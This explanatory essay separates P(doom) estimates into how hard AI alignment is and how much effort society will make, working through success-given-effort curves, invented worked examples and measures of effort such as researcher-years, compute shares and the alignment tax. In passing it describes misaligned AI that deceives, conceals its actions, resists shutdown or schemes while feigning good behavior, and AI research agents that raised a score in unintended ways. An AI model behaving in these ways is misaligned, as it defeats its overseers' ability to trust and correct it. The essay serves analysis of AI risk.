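# How hard AI alignment is and how hard society will try: separating two parts of AI risk estimates

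## Two questions inside one probability

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many researchers think that a failure of alignment in very capable systems could cause humanity to lose control of its future, and they often express this danger as a single probability. That probability depends on a technical judgment about how likely alignment is to succeed with a given amount of effort, and on a separate judgment about how much effort companies and governments will make while they compete with one another.

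Two people, Ruth and Omar, could both answer a survey by putting the chance of catastrophe at 50%, yet disagree about how hard alignment is and how hard society will try to solve it. Ruth thinks alignment is close to unsolvable. She expects an alarmed world to do everything it can, including delaying development for years and putting most of the best researchers on the problem, but she thinks this will give at best an even chance of avoiding catastrophe. Omar thinks a few years of careful work would almost certainly be enough. But he expects no developer to take that time, because any that did would fall behind a rival. He thinks developers will instead go ahead with half-tested methods and have about an even chance of avoiding catastrophe.

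### The terms behind the number

Alignment remains unsolved. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals and take the actions their developers intend, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study of what happens when those companies delegate their own research to AI. Evaluators also find it increasingly hard to tell a misaligned system from an aligned one. "Misaligned" here means, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, that a system has goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. Such a system might provide false information, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown.

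Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast AI development should go, uses the word in the same way. Other definitions are broader or narrower, and changing the definition alone can change a probability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also counts temporary losses of control. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, until they are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. He excludes voluntary handovers of power to AI, though he adds that they can make a later seizure of power easier.

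P(doom) is the informal name for a person's overall probability of an AI catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, "doom" usually covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. People have no standard method for estimating P(doom). Each person combines their own views on how soon powerful AI will come, how hard alignment is, how well governments will cope and how things might go wrong, then reports only the final number.

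It is reasonable to assign a probability to an outcome that humans can still change, though some people object to doing so. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk*, pointed out that people sensibly ask whether they will win a war, or whether a new virus will overwhelm the hospitals, although both depend hugely on what people choose to do. But a forecast of who will win the war is not much help to a general, who needs to know whether the army is short of weapons or short of allies.

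Effort means everything that goes into making AI safe: people, money, computing power, calendar time, and the commercial advantage a developer gives up. Carlsmith's 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available for alignment research will still matter even if AI systems come to do most or all of the research.

Race pressure is the incentive to spend less on safety, or to move faster, because a rival may get ahead. A company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. Governments that see AI as economically and strategically valuable face similar pressure, particularly when they believe other countries are taking fewer precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both pressures, along with a market failure that makes them worse: many of the harms fall on third parties rather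 than on the company that causes them.

### Problem profile and competence profile

Carlsmith (2025) draws the distinction most clearly in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He calls the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is the "problem profile". People are uncertain about these facts and have no control over them. They include which kinds of training lead by default to "scheming", in which a model feigns good behavior while pursuing its own goals; how much competitive ground a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to humans; and what sort of misalignment results from what sort of error in the training signal. In a harder profile, such problems appear more consistently and in a wider range of systems, and they take more effort and resources to fix.

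The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure. Carlsmith in effect measures competence by the hardest problem a civilization could survive, so a careless civilization might still avoid failure if the problem turned out to be easy. Competence is much more "up to us" than the problem is. It grows when a company acts cautiously, when rivals make verifiable commitments, or when governments enforce safety rules. The overall chance of failure depends on how likely each problem profile is and whether civilization is competent enough to avoid failure on it.

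"Avoiding failure" includes two outcomes that Carlsmith describes. Humanity keeps control in both, but it gains the main benefits of superintelligence in a victory and gives up some of them in a "costly non-failure". Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every mental task. Deciding not to build it at all could count as a costly non-failure, so someone can be very pessimistic about solving alignment as an engineering problem and still be fairly hopeful about survival.

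Carlsmith divides competence into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. He compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Safety progress and risk evaluation are largely matters of research, and they overlap because making a system safe and finding out whether it is safe are closely related. Carlsmith calls restraint especially political because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions, and he suspects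 that cheap AI labor will help less with it than with technical research. He also describes a "backdrop capacity" that underlies all three factors and includes things like trustworthy institutions and the general ability to resolve conflicts.

More than one developer is building AI. One can be cautious and good at judging risk while a competitor is neither, and each may take greater risks because it fears what the other would do with an advantage.

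The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this division when it describes what a loss of control would require. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. The propensity is largely part of the problem profile, at least for a given training method, whereas deployment is a choice people make.

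The profiles partly overlap, as the alignment tax shows. This tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Technical facts determine how large it is at a given state of knowledge, research can reduce it, and society decides whether to accept it. How low the tax needs to be depends on the competition. If careful developers had to keep pace with even extremely reckless ones, it would need to be almost zero. Carlsmith thinks it only needs to be low enough to prevent loss of control given the rivals that actually exist. By his definitions, a developer could solve alignment for its own systems and still be too late to make the world safe, because someone else's rogue AI was already loose or because more reckless actors held most of the power.

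### Why the split matters for decisions

Ruth and Omar should want an extra billion dollars, or an hour of a president's attention, spent differently. Ruth expects the world to try very hard but thinks it lacks the knowledge to succeed, so she should look for new lines of research. Omar thinks the knowledge is nearly within reach but the willingness to use it is missing, so he should put the money into agreements, inspection, regulation and other measures that let a developer slow down without falling behind its competitors.

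A third person, Lena, also says 50%. She thinks ordinary training will either give advanced AI acceptable goals without much trouble or give it bad ones that no realistic amount of work could correct, and she has no idea which. She also thinks that no halt to development would hold for long. She therefore believes that neither research nor coordination would change the risk much. All three people give the same estimate, so a policymaker who heard only that figure couldn't choose between their recommendations.

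The recommendations overlap in practice. Research that makes safety cheaper also addresses Omar's concern, because a company under race pressure is more likely to pay for it. Better evidence of danger can make an incautious developer more careful. Carlsmith supports significant effort toward restraint, but he disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to more or less abandon technical work and campaign for restraint instead. He argues that even someone who expects alignment to be difficult should think it well worth learning how to make AI systems safe, above all the ones that will do alignment research.

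He also criticizes the opposite error, writing in his 2025 essay that too many approaches seem to imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die." But he recommends improving competence wherever a bit more effort brings the largest expected gain, rather than having everyone prepare for the worst possible technical facts. Developers who insist on provable safety may neglect easier measures that would have helped in most of the likely cases, and a plan built to survive every imaginable breakthrough may end in highly coercive global government. Finding where extra effort would help most requires a view about both the problem and what people are already going to do.

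Another reason to keep the two judgments apart is that predicting that a rival will race can help cause the race, while predicting that alignment is hard doesn't change how hard it is. Carlsmith suggests that competition over AI may sometimes resemble a "stag hunt", a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does too. In that situation, a country that is certain its rival will rush ahead has a reason to rush as well. If much of someone's P(doom) comes from expecting bad behavior, the estimate depends partly on how such expectations affect behavior.

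The two questions also differ in the evidence available. People can observe today's safety budgets, laws and promises, though political will may change quickly once AI starts to transform daily life. Evidence on the technical question is harder to get. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the case for national AI races, calls the difficulty of limiting the risk an open and hotly disputed issue, partly because there can be no decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist. Researchers expect most current techniques, including training on human ratings of a model's answers, to work only over a limited range of capabilities, so success with today's models may be weak evidence about later ones.

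### What "intrinsic difficulty" can mean

The difficulty of alignment cannot be stated as a probability of success until someone specifies how much work people will do, over what period and starting from what knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, argues in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that alignment is too difficult in practice, though not impossible in principle. By alignment he means only a significant chance that anyone survives. He thinks that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The textbook wouldn't change the technical facts, so his pessimism is about how much people still need to learn and how little time they will have to learn it.

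Intrinsic difficulty is better understood as the shape of a curve that plots the chance of avoiding catastrophe against effort. Ruth's curve stays near zero for most levels of effort and reaches only 50% at the highest. Omar's starts at 50% and soon approaches 100%. Lena's is flat at 50%. If Ruth persuaded Omar that the world will make an enormous effort, his probability of catastrophe would fall to almost nothing and hers would stay the same, because they would then agree about effort but still disagree about the curve.

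In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky describes how humanity might avoid an AI takeover without handling the problem especially well. He refers to a "logistic success curve", which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. He thinks humanity is not stuck at the bottom, so every improvement helps the odds. Someone who accepted the curve but placed humanity at the bottom would expect small improvements to achieve very little, and might favor only drastic ones.

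A curve like this is still a simplification. Carlsmith warns that a single scale of "hardness" hides differences between strategies, because heavy investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might work under one problem profile and fail under another. So anyone drawing the curve has to assume something about how well people direct their effort. The curve also reflects what that person doesn't know. Lena's flat line is an average of two possible worlds, one where things go well almost regardless of effort and one where they go badly almost regardless of it. A single discovery about training could move her estimate from the middle to either extreme.

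Nobody knows how steep the real curve is because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges, no one has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. The rate may also be changing. The same paper cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. If Amodei is right, a year of work now reduces the danger more than it used to, even though the technical facts of the problem have not changed.

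## How the two parts combine into an overall risk

Anyone who holds both a success-given-effort curve and an effort forecast has committed themselves to a P(doom), even if they have never worked it out. Suppose that effort will end up at exactly one of several levels. Multiplying the probability of a level by the risk of catastrophe at that level gives the probability that people make that much effort and fail anyway. The levels don't overlap, so the overall risk R is the total across all of them:

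R = Σ P(failure | e) × P(e)

Here e is a level of effort, P(e) is the probability of that level, and P(failure | e) is the probability of catastrophe given that level, which equals one minus the height of the success curve there. Σ means "add up over every level". If effort can take any value, an integral replaces the sum. R is the average of the risks along the curve, weighted by the probabilities in the effort forecast.

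The overall risk is a single product only when all the danger comes from one level of effort, so "difficulty times neglect" is usually shorthand. If enough effort were certain to succeed, R would equal the probability of too little effort times the risk given too little effort. Omar's view is close to this. Ruth expects an enormous effort and still sees an even chance of catastrophe, so the same multiplication would miss almost all of the danger she sees.

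### Two ways to reach 51%

The table below shows the sum for two more people, Nadia and Tom, using invented numbers. Each contribution is the risk at a level times the probability of that level.

| Effort | Nadia's risk | Nadia's forecast | Contribution | Tom's risk | Tom's forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 80% | 48 points | 55% | 40% | 22 points |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 3 points | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
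| High | 5% | 5% | 0.25 points | 45% | 20% | 9 points |
| Overall | | | 51% | | | 51% |

Nadia thinks that going from low to high effort would reduce the risk by 55 percentage points, while Tom thinks it would reduce it by 10. Almost all of Nadia's risk comes from the low-effort case, so multiplying the probability of low effort by the risk given low effort (80% × 60% = 48%) gives a figure close to her total. The same calculation gives 22% for Tom, less than half of his total.

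Nobody could recover these tables from the 51% alone. With three levels of effort, a person's view contains five independent numbers (three risks and two probabilities, since the third probability is whatever remains), and the overall figure supplies only one equation. If more effort never makes things worse, the risk must be at least 51% at the lowest level and at most 51% at the highest, because an average cannot lie outside the values that go into it, but little else follows. It helps to have a second number, such as the risk in one scenario. In *What Dario Amodei misses in the adolescence*, Harlan Stewart told Liron Shapira that the risk of disaster was over 90% if someone built superintelligence with current techniques, but he put the overall probability that superintelligence will kill everyone at 60–90%, so he must see some chance that events take a better course.

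### Difficulty as an unknown amount of work

Nadia's and Tom's curves were simply made up. A more principled way to get a curve is to start from uncertainty about how much work the problem needs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that a problem has a threshold, D, and that people solve it completely once they have put in D resources and not at all before then. If everyone knew D, the success curve would be a cliff. Nobody does, so the chance of success at effort e is the probability that the threshold lies at or below e:

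P(success | e) = P(D ≤ e)

The curve then slopes because D is unknown, not because alignment can partly succeed. Omar's curve starts at 50% because he thinks there is an even chance that half-tested methods are already enough. Ruth thinks D probably lies beyond almost anything the world could manage.

Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems that people need to solve only once and cannot easily compare with earlier ones, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. For these, people often don't know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for that kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. He then suggests a simple approximation, the log-uniform distribution, in which D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest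 plausible value y. For any effort between those bounds:

P(D ≤ e) = log(e/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million person-years of work (these bounds are also invented). That range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25% probability, so it passes the test. An effort of 100,000 person-years covers two of the four and gives a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points, wherever in the range it starts. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years raises the chance of success as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, with a thousandth of the extra work. The value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total already done.

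The wider the range of possible values for D, the less a doubling of effort adds. If the range covered six factors of ten, a doubling would add only 5 points, and if it covered three, a doubling would add 10. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which applies the model to AI safety, Cotton-Barratt points out that the width matters less than one might expect, because doubling the number of factors of ten only halves the return. The total amount of work can vary by more, since it depends on when AI arrives. He asked five colleagues how many times as much work AI safety would receive if human-level AI came in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20 years. Their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30, with a median of ten. On the invented curve above, a tenfold difference in effort changes the risk by 25 points, so a forecast of effort depends partly on when AI is expected to arrive.

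The curve also changes as work continues without success. If people had already spent 10,000 person-years and knew that they had not solved the problem, they could rule out every value of D below that. The chance that 100,000 person-years in total would be enough would fall from 50% to 33%, and each further doubling would add 10 percentage points instead of 7.5. This update requires people to know whether they have succeeded. In alignment they may not, because evaluators find it hard to tell an aligned system from a misaligned one.

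Several features of alignment fit the model badly. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems are impossible, in which case the curve for the chance of success levels off below 100%. Others require a lot of routine work, and the chance of success stays at zero until that work is done. Resources also differ in quality, though he thinks accounting for this would change the results only slightly. A single threshold is harder to defend if the work required keeps growing as AI improves. The essay *Safety tax functions* contrasts problems that people solve once, such as correcting errors in a noisy signal, with problems such as computer security, where each advance creates new ways to attack. If alignment resembles computer security, D is the effort needed to reach a particular level of capability safely, and each level has its own curve.

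That essay suggests drawing lines of equal risk on a chart of safety spending against capability. Someone who expects the world to spend a certain amount on safety can find that amount on the chart and read off the risk. This works well for someone fairly sure of the amount, but for someone unsure, reading off the risk at the average level of effort gives the wrong answer. Suppose effort is equally likely to be 10,000 or 1 million person-years. On the invented curve, the chances of success are 25% and 75%, so the overall chance is 50%. But at the average effort of 505,000 person-years, the curve gives 68%. The two figures differ because the curve flattens out, so each additional person-year raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

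### The S-shaped alternative

On a chart where each step to the right multiplies effort by ten, the log-uniform curve is a straight line between its two ends. Yudkowsky has in mind the S-shaped logistic curve that Karnofsky later used, and explains it in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue on MIRI's website. One character, Amber, has invested in a careless company that makes trading drones, and she hopes good advice could raise its chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds at 1,000,000 to 1 against. Even if her advice improved them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

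The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take a project with a 15% chance of success to about 47%. Coral applies the same reasoning to competition. If a rival made the company's founder rush, his chance might fall tenfold and also go from 0.0% to 0.0%. Someone who puts humanity that far down the curve should think that ordinary race pressure does little damage, because the chance of success is already so small. The company is fictional and Coral's odds are illustrative, so the dialogue explains the shape of the curve but is not evidence of where AI alignment lies on it.

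The next table compares the log-uniform curve with two S-shaped ones. On both S-shaped curves, every tenfold increase in effort multiplies the odds of success by five. One reaches a 50% chance of success at 100,000 person-years and the other at a billion. All the numbers are invented.

| Person-years of effort | Log-uniform | S-curve, 50% at 100,000 | S-curve, 50% at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
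| 1,000 | 0% | 4% | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 17% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 75% | 83% | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 100% | 96% | 4% |

The two curves that cross 50% at the same point never differ by more than about 8 percentage points in the table, so someone who accepted either one would give much the same advice. Moving the midpoint has a much larger effect, because the S-curve centered on a billion person-years stays near zero throughout the range. Whether returns are "logarithmic" or "logistic" may therefore matter much less than how far away the midpoint is. An S-shaped curve is also consistent with the threshold model. It spreads the probability of D differently, with most of it near the midpoint and a thin tail on each side.

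A point on the curve can hide a further kind of uncertainty. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) describes a campaigner who sees even odds that a city council will pass a bill. The council members may be undecided, or the mayor may already have settled how they will vote, and the campaigner doesn't know which way. The odds are even in both cases, but lobbying looks much more promising if the members are undecided. The article is mainly about whether humanity will reach a very good future if it survives, but it applies the same reasoning to survival.

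Forethought calls beliefs "middling" when they put the true chance of success somewhere in between, and "polarized" when they put it close to either zero or one. Its model assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount, α. If the true chance is p, a little extra effort adds α × p(1 − p). A person who is unsure of p has to average this over all the values it might take, which gives:

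expected gain = α × [m(1 − m) − Var(p)]

where m is their average estimate of p and Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how widely their estimates are spread. Someone certain that p is 50% gets 0.25α. Someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 99% also has an average of 50%, but gets only 0.0099α, about a twenty-fifth as much. Lena's view is an extreme version of this.

Less extreme beliefs carry a smaller penalty. Using its best guess about the chance of a very good future, Forethought found that allowing for this uncertainty cut the expected gain from extra work by about 60%, and noted how small such penalties were even for distributions that made the outcome look almost predetermined. It guesses that the penalty is smaller still when the goal is survival, partly because nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed. The calculation depends on α being the same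 in easy and hard worlds. If a year of research shifted the odds much more in hard worlds, where researchers had more left to discover, polarized beliefs would reduce the expected gain by less than the formula implies.

### When effort responds to difficulty

Nadia and Tom each had one effort forecast, however hard alignment turned out to be. In reality people might work harder if AI systems gave clear signs of trouble. They might also do less, because a harder problem makes safety more expensive and race pressure gives each developer a reason to avoid the cost. Suppose that an easy world and a hard world are equally likely, and that effort is either low or high, with these invented risks:

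| | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| High effort | 2% | 30% | 16% |

Suppose also that the overall probability of high effort is 50%. If effort is independent of difficulty, the overall risk is the average of 45% and 16%, or 30.5%. If the world makes a high effort 90% of the time when alignment is hard and 10% of the time when it is easy, the risk falls to 22.1%. If those two percentages are swapped, it rises to 38.9%. The table of risks and the overall chance of high effort are the same in all three cases, but the overall risk changes because high effort removes 50 points of risk in the hard world and only 8 in the easy one.

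Carlsmith, who weights the chance of avoiding failure on each problem profile by how likely that profile is, starts from difficulty, while the formula at the start of this section starts from effort. Both divide up the same four possibilities. In the case where effort follows difficulty, each combination contributes this much to the overall risk:

| | Easy world | Hard world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
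| Low effort | 4.5 points | 4 points | 8.5 points |
| High effort | 0.1 points | 13.5 points | 13.6 points |
| Total | 4.6 points | 17.5 points | 22.1 points |

Adding across the rows first gives the sum over levels of effort, and adding down the columns first gives Carlsmith's sum over levels of difficulty (converted from success to failure), so the totals must match. His version has the advantage of allowing effort to change with difficulty. But his figure for each profile already combines how hard people will try with how much their effort will achieve, so anyone who wants to know what more effort would do has to separate the two again.

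### Observing effort and setting it

In the case where effort follows difficulty, high effort is a sign of higher risk, even though it reduces the risk whether alignment is hard or easy. Suppose an observer can see how much effort people are making but not how hard alignment is. If effort is high, there is a 90% chance that alignment is hard, and the risk is 27.2%. If effort is low, alignment is probably easy, and the risk is only 17%. But a government that could set effort regardless of difficulty would face a risk of 16% if it made effort high and 45% if it made effort low.

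Statisticians distinguish these questions by writing P(failure | e) for the risk when effort turns out to be e, and P(failure | do(e)) for the risk when someone sets it to e. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, the two differ when a common cause affects both effort and risk and nobody has accounted for it. Difficulty is the common cause here, since it raises both. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees it on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on themselves learns nothing about the season.

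The table sets out all three patterns of effort.

| Pattern of effort | Risk if observers see high effort | Risk if observers see low effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to difficulty | 16% | 45% | 30.5% |
| Higher when alignment is hard | 27.2% | 17% | 22.1% |
| Higher when alignment is easy | 4.8% | 73% | 38.9% |

Setting effort high gives a risk of 16% in every row, and setting it low gives 45%, so high effort removes 29 points of risk. When effort is higher in the easy world, the observed difference instead overstates this effect, at 68 points.

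The formula for R always gives the right total when it uses the risks that go with observed effort. When it uses the risks that follow from setting effort, the total is guaranteed to be right only if effort is unrelated to difficulty. A person could give good answers to questions like "how risky would AI be if the world were made to try hard?", weight them by an honest forecast of effort, and arrive at 30.5% when their own beliefs imply 22.1%. They still need the risks that follow from setting effort when deciding whether to fund more safety work. But do(e) also assumes that setting effort leaves everything else as it was. If a law forced reluctant companies to hire safety researchers, the research might be worse than if the same companies had hired them willingly, and then 16% would be too optimistic.

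### Whether the split is artificial

Some people would object to separating the two parts, arguing that alignment has no difficulty independent of what people choose to build. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that talk of P(doom) encourages people to think "AI" comes with a particular chance of doom, when they should give the chance for a particular route, such as scaling up language models. The post adds that people usually mean the chance on the current trajectory, and leave unclear whether that trajectory includes their own actions. If developers can choose a safer kind of system, then difficulty depends partly on their choices, which makes the two parts harder to separate.

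The objection is right about loosely defined curves. One reader of the post replied that unusually thoughtful policies might halve the risk, but that attempts at a pause could increase it by letting a less responsible organization build superintelligence first. A broad definition of effort would include both, so the curve could rise, fall or do both, depending on which kind of effort people added.

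People's choices change which technical facts matter, but not the facts themselves. Carlsmith's examples of such facts mostly concern what would happen if developers did something, such as which training methods would lead to scheming. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 person-years of safety work would leave a 50% risk if developers scaled up language models and a 20% risk if they built narrower systems. The risk at that level of effort then depends on the route, and each route has its own curve. If developers are 70% likely to scale up language models and 30% likely to build narrower systems, the overall risk at 100,000 person-years is 41%. Persuading them to switch would change the 70% and the 30%, which are part of the forecast, but would not change either curve.

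The sum therefore still works as long as e means a stated amount and kind of effort on a stated type of system. Another reader of the same post thought that even "scaling up language models" was too vague, and that a useful condition would need a lot of detail. Each added detail makes a curve easier to interpret but gives the forecast more combinations to cover.

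## What counts as effort and how it is measured

A forecast of effort can be combined with a success curve only if both use the same unit. The examples so far counted effort in person-years, but people also measure it in money, computing power, months of delay and capability given up. There is no fixed way to convert between these units, so two people who both expect ten times as much effort may expect very different things. Some forecasters instead describe several kinds of effort together, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does with levels of political will.

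### Researcher-years and money

A researcher-year is a year of full-time work by one person. It suits the threshold model because it measures the amount of work, regardless of cost. But someone has to decide who counts as a safety researcher. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a LessWrong post, tries to total all the work on AI safety since 2001, including academic and part-time work. Its estimates, which came from Claude and ChatGPT, ranged from about 3,500 to 26,000 person-years, mostly because the models scaled up a published count of full-time safety staff by different amounts. On the invented log-uniform curve from 1,000 to 10 million person-years, the difference between those two figures changes the probability of success by about 22 percentage points.

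A headcount also counts a beginner's year the same as an expert's, and a year spent on a dead end the same as a year spent on the idea that works. Weighting the years by ability and relevance would help, but the weights would depend on which research someone expects to matter, which is part of the disagreement about how hard alignment is.

Measuring effort in money includes things that a headcount leaves out, such as computing power, human feedback on models' answers, and outside auditors. It also allows comparisons with other large projects, such as the Apollo program, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money according to the same post. Dividing a budget by the cost of a researcher-year shows how many researcher-years it can buy, but only if there are enough suitable people to hire. At $500,000 per researcher-year, a billion dollars would pay for 2,000 researcher-years, but if only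 500 more people can do the work, most of the money will go to higher salaries or less useful projects.

### Work that has to happen in order

Hiring more people doesn't help with steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose solving alignment takes 2,000 person-years of experiments, which any number of people can share, and three theoretical advances, each of which takes a small team five years and builds on the one before. With 200 people, the experiments take ten years and the whole project takes 15. With 2,000 people, the experiments take one year and the project still takes 15. Two thousand people working for one year put in as many person-years as 200 people working for ten, but the smaller group will have finished two advances and the larger group none.

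Many people can work at once on experiments that test how current models behave, but the theoretical work of finding the right concepts for understanding artificial minds may be much harder to divide up. Nobody knows how much of alignment is like each kind of work.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) makes a similar point about research in general. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but doing the same research twice produces almost nothing extra. Trammell therefore proposes that effective research effort is limited either by raw inputs, such as people and chips, or by the ability to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. Even a lab with unlimited chips would face delays, because each training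 run contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how tight these limits are.

Calendar time captures this constraint. Lead time also captures competition, because it counts only the months before a rival catches up. Lead time can depend on what the leader does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models.

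Measuring effort in months leaves out how many people are working and when the months come. The group thinks a month late in the takeoff period, when AI is advancing from automating coding to beating top human experts, is worth more than an earlier one, because going too fast is more dangerous by then and smarter AI systems can do more of the safety research. So "six months of lead time" could mean half a year of work by a few dozen people on today's models, or by a vast number of AI systems doing research on much more dangerous models.

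### When AI systems do the research

Staff numbers become a less informative measure of effort as AI does more of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one. It is a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Methods are scored by how much of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the fully trained strong model they close. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and that the nine copies closed 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

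At 2,000 hours to a working year, those 800 hours come to 0.4 researcher-years, and a full year at the same rate would cost $44,000. An hour of AI labor is not interchangeable with an hour of a person's work, even though this price makes it look extremely cheap. The problem had a score that a computer could calculate, so the agents could try ideas and keep what worked. They also found ways to raise the score that the researchers had not intended. Anthropic concludes in its technical account that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

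The experiment also shows why research done differs from research applied. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents worked on small, freely available models and that the gains vanished in production. Counting hours would show a sharp rise in safety effort, though the work made no difference to the systems people were using.

A million AI agents would also not be equivalent to a million independent researchers. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than humans, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But copies of a model currently share the same biases too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

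Even when labor is cheap, people have to decide how much of it to use. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith warns that automation could fail simply because people don't put enough computing power, money and staff into it.

### A share of computing power

If computing power can substitute for researchers, the share of it that a company gives to safety becomes a more useful measure of effort. The share reflects how the company ranks safety against its other goals, and an auditor with enough access can check it. But it does not measure the amount of computing power used for safety. A company that keeps its share at 10% while doubling its total doubles its safety computing, and a large company at 5% may do more than a small one at 50%. Converting a share into AI labor requires knowing the company's total computing power and how much research each unit can do.

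In its August 2026 proposal, the AI Futures Project suggested that the US government require frontier companies to use minimum shares of their computing power for certain purposes, for example at least 70% for running models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. The customer share would let companies keep earning money while slowing development. To close a loophole, companies would agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

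The requirement to publish is there because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Most projects are probably a mixture of the two, and companies know much more about their own work than regulators do. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would have to publish the results, so it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors could then mostly check whether the company had published the work, rather than judge its purpose.

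Companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them through publication, which would make the research less relevant to the systems they sell. The group therefore suggests allowing some exceptions to publication, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities. The government could raise the share to around 25% once the rules were working.

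The categories are hard to keep apart. In its own projections, the group assumes that the safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. A fixed share would also gain most of its extra time while capabilities are fairly low, when the group thinks time is less valuable.

The same plan can count as a great deal of effort when measured in months of delay and as none when measured by the share of computing power used for safety research. For example, the simplest version of the proposal is a pause in which all computing power goes to outside customers. This would stop frontier training and allow more time, but it would leave no computing power for safety research.

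### The alignment tax

The alignment tax measures effort by what a developer gives up. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, separates lost performance, the expense of doing the alignment work, and the time it takes to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Researchers often measure lost performance as a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it this way:

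tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the score on a broad set of tests. A negative tax means that safety training improved the score. Leike suggests converting lost performance into computing power instead. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, it needs twice the computing power to run, so the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%.

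An alignment tax means little unless the level of safety is fixed, because a developer can usually lower the tax by accepting a less safe system. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Jeremy Canale, 2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a set safety target.

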